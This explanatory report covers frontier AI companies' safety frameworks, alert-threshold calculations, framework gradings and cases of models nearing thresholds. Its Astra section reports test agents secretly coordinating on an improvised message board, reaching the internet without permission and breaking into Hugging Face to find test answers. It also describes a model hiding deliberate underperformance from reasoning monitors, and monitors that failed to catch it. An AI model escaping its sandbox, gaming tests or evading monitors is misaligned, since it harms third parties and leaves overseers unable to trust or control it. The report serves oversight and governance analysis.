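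In the worst case, a model passes the alert the day after a test. The company finds out two months later and then spends six months building safeguards, so its models improve for eight months in total. Eight months is two doublings, which multiply the task length by four. The alert therefore has to sit at a quarter of the threshold, or 16 hours. In general:

alert = T / 2^((L + I) / d)

Here T is the capability threshold, L is the lead time for safeguards, I is the interval between tests, and d is the time capability takes to double. If d falls from four months to two, the task length doubles four times in the same eight months, a 16-fold increase, so the alert has to drop to 4 hours.

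| Change to the example | Where the alert has to sit |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16 hours |
| Tests every month instead of every two | About 19 hours |
| Safeguards take three months instead of six | About 27 hours |
| Safeguards take twelve months | About 6 hours |
| Capability doubles every two months | 4 hours |
| Tests bring out only half of what the model can do | 8 hours |

In this example, testing twice as often helps much less than building half the safeguards in advance, because the lead time is three times as long as the testing interval.

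If a company underestimates the pace of progress, its margin can be too small. Suppose it sets its alert at 16 hours because it expects capability to double every four months, but capability actually doubles every two. If the company notices after two months, the model can already do 32-hour tasks. Two months later it will reach the 64-hour threshold, with the safeguards still four months from ready. If training continues anyway, the model will be able to do 256-hour tasks by the time the safeguards are ready. A cautious company would use the fastest doubling time it finds plausible instead of its best guess.

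Weak testing has a similar effect. If the tests bring out only half of a model's ability, a model that scores 16 hours can do 32-hour tasks and is one doubling closer to the threshold than it looks. The company can restore its margin by lowering the alert to a measured 8 hours, but it has to know roughly how weak its tests are.

It could also allow for every worry at once: a two-month doubling time, tests that bring out half the ability, and a danger that actually begins at 32 hours. The alert would then be set at one hour. If none of these worries proved justified, the alert would go off two years early, and staff might well learn to ignore it.

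The formula also assumes that capability grows smoothly along a single scale, but models can improve in jumps, and nobody knows how many hours of work correspond to the ability to help with a biological weapon.

Anthropic's first policy instead aimed for a fixed sixfold margin in effective compute, which runs out sooner when progress is faster. Sixfold growth takes a little over two and a half doublings, or about ten months if effective compute doubles every four months and about five if it doubles every two.

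Anthropic gave up the sixfold figure in 2024, apparently for the more basic reason that it could not confidently predict the size of its buffer. To place an alert at one-sixth of the danger point, a company has to know how a model's test results will change as its effective compute grows sixfold, and Anthropic did not. The formula has the same weakness, since T and d are both estimates. But if a company publishes its estimates, outsiders can at least see what the alert depends on and dispute it.

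### Deciding, stopping and starting again

Under METR's template for companies behind the frontier, a company whose model has passed the early benchmarks runs its full set of tests whenever a model has four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. The six-month rule is needed because people find better ways of using a model even when the model has not changed.

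The surveyed experts strongly supported testing before release (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with each new version (1.30), but were less enthusiastic about testing during training (0.83). The lower score is a little surprising, because a company that waits until a model is finished to test it may already have built something dangerous that thieves could steal.

METR's template makes one person responsible for ensuring that the tests happen and that safeguards keep up with the model's abilities. A committee and an outside organisation, rather than that person alone, decide which dangerous abilities the company can rule out. Dividing the work this way makes sense given the experts' concerns. The statement they agreed with second most (1.54) was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to the companies themselves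 (0.79) for checking whether a model has exceeded a threshold.

A plan should list actions for training, internal use and release separately, because the danger can arise at different points. In METR's sample plan, a company needs strong protection for the weights before it develops a model that could help non-experts with chemical or biological weapons. It also needs identity checks, monitoring and filters before it releases the model, but the plan lists nothing extra for internal use. If a model could automate much of AI research, the company needs a safety case before employees use it, showing that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration. This also requires approval from both a governance board and an outside organisation.

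METR also recommends very strong security for the automated researcher, at or above level 4 on RAND's scale, but concedes that nobody had yet developed the required measures. A company may be unable to carry out the action it chose in advance, so its plan also needs a default for that case.

METR's template sets a deadline for its default. The company has four weeks from the start of testing a model to confirm that its security matches the model's abilities. If it cannot, it must halt further frontier development and must not deploy the model until it can. Without a deadline, a company could go on assessing a model for months while training continued. After a successful review, the company can scale up training only as far as a safety case allows, and the committee and the outside organisation must have approved that case.

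Experts agreed, though not overwhelmingly (0.83), that a company should pause development and deployment if it exceeds a capability threshold and cannot put adequate safeguards in place. The broader statement that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development averaged only 0.50 and divided the experts more than almost any other statement. They also agreed (1.13) that it remains unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which abilities. That makes it hard to write the conditions for resuming, but a company that has not written them in advance will have to do so while its most valuable project is paused.

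When a model crosses METR's early thresholds, the responsible team also has to notify the chief executive, the outside auditor and the whole organisation. It should already have given the chief executive and staff periodic forecasts, so the news should not surprise them. Schuett and colleagues found that experts wanted companies to inform their board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04). Respondents from the private sector showed much less support for telling a public body (0.50) than everyone else did (1.33).

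METR suggests that a committee approve any change to a plan at least two weeks before it takes effect, and that the company publish the change when it adopts it and keep a log of changes with links to old versions. The two-week delay would prevent a company from weakening its plan in the middle of an emergency, though a determined company could still weaken it by waiting.

### What the published plans contain

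In December 2025 METR compared the twelve plans that companies had published by then and counted how many contained each of nine common elements.

| Element | Plans that contain it, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the plan | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
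| How often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Every plan describes safeguards and some form of oversight, but a third lack conditions for halting development. Three plans, those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA, set no capability thresholds, so it is unclear what an alert would warn about.

METR's list has no separate entries for alert thresholds, the person who decides, or conditions for resuming, so we can't tell from its count how common they are. The list also covers older versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's plans. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause, so the figures for halting are out of date.

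The count shows only whether a plan deals with a subject, so a company that "may consider" halting can count the same as one that promises to halt. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, graded how firm and detailed the twelve companies' plans are (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). They scored each plan on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each. "We may" earned less than "we will". Two researchers first scored the plans, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

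The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight.

| Group | Median | Best company | Score from copying the best text on every criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and describing risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
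| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI got 33%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. In their abstract, Stelling and colleagues write that a company could reach 51% by adopting the best practice of every peer, but their detailed results give 54%. The difference comes from the group on acceptable risk and thresholds, where the summary has 28% instead of 39%. Since 28% is OpenAI's score in that group, 54% looks correct. Either figure is about three times the median score.

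The plans did fairly well at explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with development or deployment, which it needs to know on the day of an alert. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. Elsewhere the grades were much worse than METR's count would suggest. METR found nine plans that address how often to test, but seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on this. METR found eight with conditions for halting development, but no plan scored above 50% for a clear commitment to stop. OpenAI, for example, promises to halt development at its Critical threshold but does not address withdrawing a model it has already released. xAI writes only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

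No plan scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI has its staff set passing scores for safeguards, but its framework does not list them. A company that has stopped a release needs such targets to decide when it can resume, and outsiders need them to judge whether it resumed too soon.

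The plans also scored very badly on identifying dangers not already on a company's list. Nine companies got 0% and the other three got no more than 10%. If nobody tests for an ability, no alert will go off when a model gains it. Safeguards against loss of control, where a model acts against its developers' wishes, had a median score of 6%. The median for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic, which has a Responsible Scaling Officer, scored well.

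Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote, not what they do, so a score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic was a third of the way to being prepared. A company with strong internal practices and a short document would score badly. A company's practices can also fall short of its document. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share test results. They also checked whether a plan has a threshold, not whether the threshold is sensible, so a plan with a threshold far too high to catch anything could still earn a good score.

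The ranking also depends on which documents are graded. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind here, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it counted more than the frameworks. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the plan of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They graded the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February 2026 rewrite.

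The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's chief executive, told Semafor that companies at first did not even write down their plans, and that doing so was a big step for many of them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent assessment that covers the newer versions. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades for safety frameworks can be compared with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

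| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Anthropic's grade rose after it rewrote its policy, even though the Future of Life Institute recommends that it return to the pause commitments it backed away from. The rise may be due to Anthropic's comparatively detailed framework and its commitments to outside audits, both of which the institute praises, but the institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. The grades also reflect more than the documents, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D- without publishing a framework. The institute attributes those grades largely to Chinese regulation.

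The institute mainly complains that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. It wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Stelling and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but the institute grades frameworks under the same four headings as they do, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the methods were unrelated.

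### Should a plan be this specific?

Companies can reply that a very specific plan soon goes out of date. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on these grounds, saying they offer flexibility while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic had to redefine its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, and OpenAI abandoned its original method for checking safeguards because it considered the method flawed.

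METR's template for companies behind the frontier shows how thresholds based on benchmark scores can become outdated. To help companies choose their early thresholds, it lists scores for models such as o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. If a leading company had copied those scores into its plan and never updated them, every new model it built would now cross the thresholds. METR does expect companies to update them.

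Precise numbers can also distort behaviour. The experts in the survey agreed (1.20) that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. A company that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard has a reason to look for tests on which its model falls just short of the threshold.

Companies also disagree about the baseline, or what to compare a model with. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether a model makes possible something that existing tools, including other companies' models, do not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards the question as open. It says a fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline permits what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model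 adds too little risk to cross a threshold but the total keeps growing.

Stelling and colleagues argue that when a plan is full of "may" and "as appropriate", outsiders cannot predict what the company will do or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They suggest that such a document may still help the company learn, but it is a poor basis for holding the company to account. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote many of these plans, similarly says that decisions about safety may become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance.

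Flexibility makes sense for test scores, benchmarks and particular safeguards, which age quickly. But a company does not need better science to write down who decides, whom they must tell, what happens if the safeguards are late, or how it can amend the plan. The grades support this distinction. A company that copied the best text from all twelve plans would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% on acceptable risk and thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may be failing to adopt governance practices that already exist, whereas good methods for setting thresholds may not exist yet.

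One reason for caution about the 75% is that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers count as leading developers. A company with weaker models may find it easy to promise a halt because it does not expect to need one.

A plan can fix a rule while letting the numbers change. METR's template has companies keep their early warning scores in a separate document, which they can update as long as they record each change and justify it in public. An alert threshold could work the same way. The company would promise that the alert will always leave enough time for one testing interval plus the full lead time for safeguards, even at the fastest pace of progress it considers plausible, and would recalculate the threshold after each round of tests.

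This arrangement depends on companies explaining their changes, which they have done inconsistently. In version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, one threshold gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example. Version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", a phrase the company's plan still uses. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so they could not tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more leeway. Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 removed a bigger promise, but the company published its reasons at length. Readers who disagreed with those reasons could still learn what had changed without comparing the two versions line by line.

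## What have companies done when a model neared a threshold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had models reach or approach a threshold since early 2025. The first cases led to extra safeguards and more testing, but no company announced a pause. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped some training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

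### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic first switched on its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, because it could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

In October 2024, seven months before it first used the safeguards, Anthropic published a non-binding outline of them. It planned filters, special access for trusted users, slower and more thorough checks after the model had answered, and quick fixes for any new way round these protections. To protect the weights, it planned to require more than one person to authorise access and to plant fake weights that would expose intruders. Many of the security measures were already in place.

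Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the attackers the standard had to stop. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been, since an employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop. But because the change came just before the standard applied, outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would have met the old version.

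OpenAI's models were approaching its High threshold for biology in June 2025. The company described at the time how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding its tests, working with outside experts and adding security controls, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its later post about its Astra model. About a month later it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

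OpenAI still treats models as High when the evidence is uncertain. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of whether Astra could help someone solve problems in a biology laboratory. Astra refused to answer many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
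| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that usually comes from hands-on experience | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, but it passed the test of hands-on knowledge only because OpenAI counted refusals. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the tests Astra passed because they may have become too easy to show differences between models. OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway, but acknowledged that further laboratory studies could change that conclusion.

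Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional levels on all four tests for the Critical threshold in biology, but OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses that threshold. The company is writing four detailed scenarios of how an attack might unfold, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to work out which abilities to test and which safeguards to consider.

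Two Google DeepMind models also reached alert thresholds in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for cyberattacks, though not the Critical Capability Level itself, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think later reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The cyber alert worked as the plan intended, but extra testing is a small burden, so the response is weak evidence of what Google DeepMind would do if an alert threatened to delay an important model.

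### Anthropic and automated research

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated research, which at the time meant being able to fully automate entry-level AI research. If it had, Anthropic's policy would have required a written argument identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

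Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It also said that the possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published a version of the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February.

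Anthropic handled the uncertain threshold sensibly by doing much of the work that a crossing would have required without first settling whether the model had crossed it. Two weeks later, it rewrote its policy and made regular risk reports a general requirement. It has since redefined the threshold, so "not crossed" means something different for Opus 4.6 than for later models.

Anthropic has also restricted a model when no threshold required it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called the release "deliberately more conservative".

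According to Axios, Anthropic also published a post that month warning about models that improve themselves and calling for a global pause in AI development, but it did not pause its own. After OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). But by then, Axios reported, Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

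### OpenAI and Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In August, OpenAI found that Astra, a model that had not been involved in the break-in, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
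| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, fixes some of the weaknesses and later resumes its cyber tests |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, begins stopping tests, traces the break-in to its agents and discloses it |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
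| 18 August | It discloses the two-week training pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It releases Astra as GPT-6 Astra, with restricted cyber functions |

#### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI tested Astra with both benchmarks and supervised attacks on real software. In one benchmark, Astra had to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed too recently to be in Astra's training data. Astra did much better on this test than the older GPT-5.6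 Sol, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

Staff also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. Human experts supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In a similar test on an operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

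Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for Sol. But it did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Different test conditions may partly explain why Irregular's results differed from those of OpenAI's experts, who had given Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents. Irregular tested it without access to the public internet.

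OpenAI's definition of Critical includes attacks on "many" well-defended systems but gives no number. Its own experts reported success against a browser and an operating system. To avoid the designation, OpenAI could have argued that these were too few and cited Irregular's results in support. It took the more cautious view, though the designation may also have had commercial value. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the company sees sales of its models for cyber defence as a crucial source of revenue.

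#### What OpenAI stopped

On 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

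Many projects were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first. It had also decided to delay its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tried smaller ones, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models were aligned.

It is hard to say whether this was the halt OpenAI had promised for a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August, Astra's official status was only that OpenAI could not rule out Critical, and the framework has no separate rule for that case. The nearest provision covers models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI added the extra safeguards that provision calls for and applied them to ongoing work without waiting for a final decision.

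OpenAI had already restarted the large training run when it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. In the same announcement, it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never officially considered Astra Critical while also considering its safeguards inadequate, and it never had to apply the halt rule in full.

The extra weeks of testing gave OpenAI better evidence, so the sequence may have an innocent explanation. But it also shows a weakness in the plan, because a company could leave a model's status undecided until the safeguards are ready and meanwhile choose for itself how much development to stop. Anthropic's 2025 rule, by contrast, required the company to apply the stricter safeguards while it remained uncertain.

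The September announcement is also the closest OpenAI has come to publishing a Critical standard for cybersecurity. Safeguards must reliably stop malicious users from developing attacks on well-defended systems, and the company must be able to detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI did not give measurable targets for either requirement.

#### Did the break-in or the threshold cause the pause?

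OpenAI had been testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and they were looking for answers to their test questions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the delay to its frontier reinforcement learning among its responses to the incident. The company also locked away the research model's weights, and Forlini reported that it later deactivated the model.

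The break-in certainly led to the first restrictions. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. Axios reported that a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference, in the week of the Astra finding but before the company announced it, that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

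The dates suggest that the break-in also caused the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. When OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August, it said the pause was over and smaller training runs were under way. The pause must therefore have started by about 4 August, but OpenAI did not conclude until the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical. Staff may already have suspected that Astra was unusually capable, and "two weeks" may be a rounded figure. Still, OpenAI later said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, and a spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time to make it safe.

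OpenAI has sometimes emphasized the models' growing abilities more. According to Forlini, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the company had paused some training to meet the right standards for "the new level of capabilities in front of us" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model*, 2026).

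The threshold clearly caused some of the later measures. From 7 August OpenAI stopped Astra work that did not meet the new requirements and extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra and restricted the model's cyber functions at release. The long hold on larger training runs, which were for future versions of Astra, probably had both causes.

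So the break-in seems to have stopped the training, and the threshold then made it harder to resume work on Astra. We therefore don't know whether a finding that Astra might be Critical would have stopped training by itself. We also don't know how soon OpenAI would have found the weaknesses in its research systems without the break-in. If the break-in hadn't happened, OpenAI might have kept developing Astra on infrastructure that less capable models had already escaped from.

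#### What had OpenAI decided in advance?

Before the summer, OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold, named the people who would advise and decide on it, and promised safeguards during development. It also had misuse filters and a programme that gives vetted security specialists wider access, and could extend both from its High-capability models to Astra.

OpenAI worked out much of the rest under pressure, writing the stronger security requirements for research in the weeks after the break-in. It also introduced alignment tests that new versions of Astra had to pass before staff could use them, and a period of restricted internal use before wider access. The natural time to make these rules would have been the framework update it had planned before reaching Critical.

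OpenAI had not published conditions for restarting either. It said on 18 August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before beginning its largest run, but did not say how much would be enough. Ten days later it restarted a large run it had paused, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place.

The most serious gap was in deciding who should stop a test. One team saw an agent use the message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff decided the test could continue. When another team responded to the outage in July, its leaders did not know the message board existed. The team's repairs happened to erase it, and the agents built another within days.

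OpenAI already had an incident response plan for AI safety. It is now adding clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. These rules take little effort to settle in advance, and they might have helped more on 27 June than a better definition of Critical.

OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on its main training runs and on internal use of its models, which it considered riskiest. The monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not cover the tests involved in the break-in. Capability tests can be especially risky because testers remove safeguards to find out the most a model can do. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company improved the monitors using what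 it learned from the incident.

There was also some doubt about who was in charge of carrying out the framework. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed severe risks. OpenAI denied this to ETV Bharat and said the leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety.

#### What safeguards did Astra have at release?

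OpenAI initially gave full access to Astra's cyber abilities only to a small group, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write an attack that proves a flaw is real, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

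The standard version of Astra also refused more of the harmful cyber requests written to get round its training, 91.5% compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's other filters were switched off for this test. Four private companies then tried to defeat the full set of safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's automated searches found some new methods, which the company says it has addressed.

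OpenAI tested whether Astra would behave as the agents had in July by giving it very difficult cyber tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its system card to explain how this test related to the model's training and to warn that an absence of failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

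OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, not to the company's total. The system first looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity, then has other AI systems examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI now uses similar monitoring for customers, and it can automatically pause or end a task that looks dangerous. For some types of connection to the model, it can only send an alert.

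Astra may be better than earlier models at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor caught less than 11% of these cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning much better than Sol. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra actually evaded monitors.

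OpenAI found these weaknesses mostly when it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that the model could hide complex reasoning in ordinary text. But it concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra deliberately underperforming. This is a problem for the whole framework, because a company can only tell that a model is near a threshold if the tests show the model's full capabilities.

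### The cases compared

| Case | What set it off | What the plan required | What the company did | Timing | What it published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | It could not show that the model was far enough below the weapons threshold | Stricter safeguards | Released the model with the safeguards | Preparation public seven months earlier | An outline in advance and a report at release |
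| OpenAI, biology, 2025 | Models were approaching High | Start work on safeguards early and have them ready before release | Strengthened safeguards, then treated ChatGPT agent as High | About a month between the warning and the release | Its preparations and a system card |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | The model reached the alert for cyberattacks | A response plan | Tested more often and sped up work on safeguards | Under way when it reported the alert | Test results and a short account of the response |
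| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Automated research was harder to rule out | A written argument about misalignment only if the model crossed the threshold | Judged that it had not, but assessed the risk of sabotage anyway | Promised when it launched the previous model | Its conclusion and a version of the sabotage report |
| OpenAI, Astra, 2026 | It could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and later concluded that Astra had it | Safeguards during development, and a halt until it had specified Critical standards | Paused work that fell short, added monitoring and restricted access | 27 days from the first announcement to release | Several announcements and a system card |

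Astra's safeguards took more than those 27 days to build, because OpenAI had been working on its research security since July and built on protections it already had. Still, OpenAI had little time between the two thresholds. It released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and only six months later it could not rule out Critical. If it had specified its Critical safeguards at the February release, it would have had about six months to build them before it needed them for Astra.

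## Which companies have published a plan?

In December 2025, METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments. Four companies had joined the original sixteen signatories by then, so twelve of the twenty signatories had kept their promise to publish a framework.

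Most of the companies published their plans around the February 2025 deadline set in Seoul. METR counted twelve plans in March 2025, including one from xAI that was still a draft, and the count stayed at twelve for the rest of the year.

The total for December 2026 is less certain. Four of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 still had no framework: Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. The institute did not cover the other signatories that had missed the deadline. Since January 2026, California has also required large frontier developers to publish a framework, so the total of twelve may now be too low.

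The total also depends on what counts as a plan. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists both companies separately from the twelve, and including them would make fourteen. In December 2025, only seven plans had both capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. The Frontier Model Forum has written of "more than a dozen" companies, which would fit a slightly looser definition than METR's.

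The table gives the latest version known for each company. The entries for Naver, Magic, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA are based on METR's comparison from December 2025, so those companies may have changed their plans since.

| Company | First published | Latest known version | Stated action at a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3.4, July 2026 | Carries out its own measures and justifies the remaining risk; no general promise to pause |
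| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2, April 2025, with a rewrite under way | Safeguards before release at High; halts development at Critical until it has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3.1, April 2026 | Safety case before release; training may continue if security is adequate |
| Naver | 2024 | Original | Has conditions for halting release, but not development |
| Magic | 2024 | Original | Has conditions for halting development, but not release |
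| Meta | February 2025 | 2, April 2026 | Releases or develops the model further only if safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 | Pauses development and release if it cannot reduce the risk enough |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Original | No release without adequate safeguards; no promise to halt development |
| G42 | February 2025 | Original | Has conditions for halting both development and release |
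| Cohere | February 2025 | Original | No capability thresholds and no conditions for halting |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | August 2025, possibly updated since | Has conditions for halting release, but not development |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | Original | No capability thresholds, but has conditions for halting development |

Some companies update these documents much more often than others. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year, but no second version is known. Amazon may have reviewed the framework without revising it, though AI has changed a good deal since it was published.

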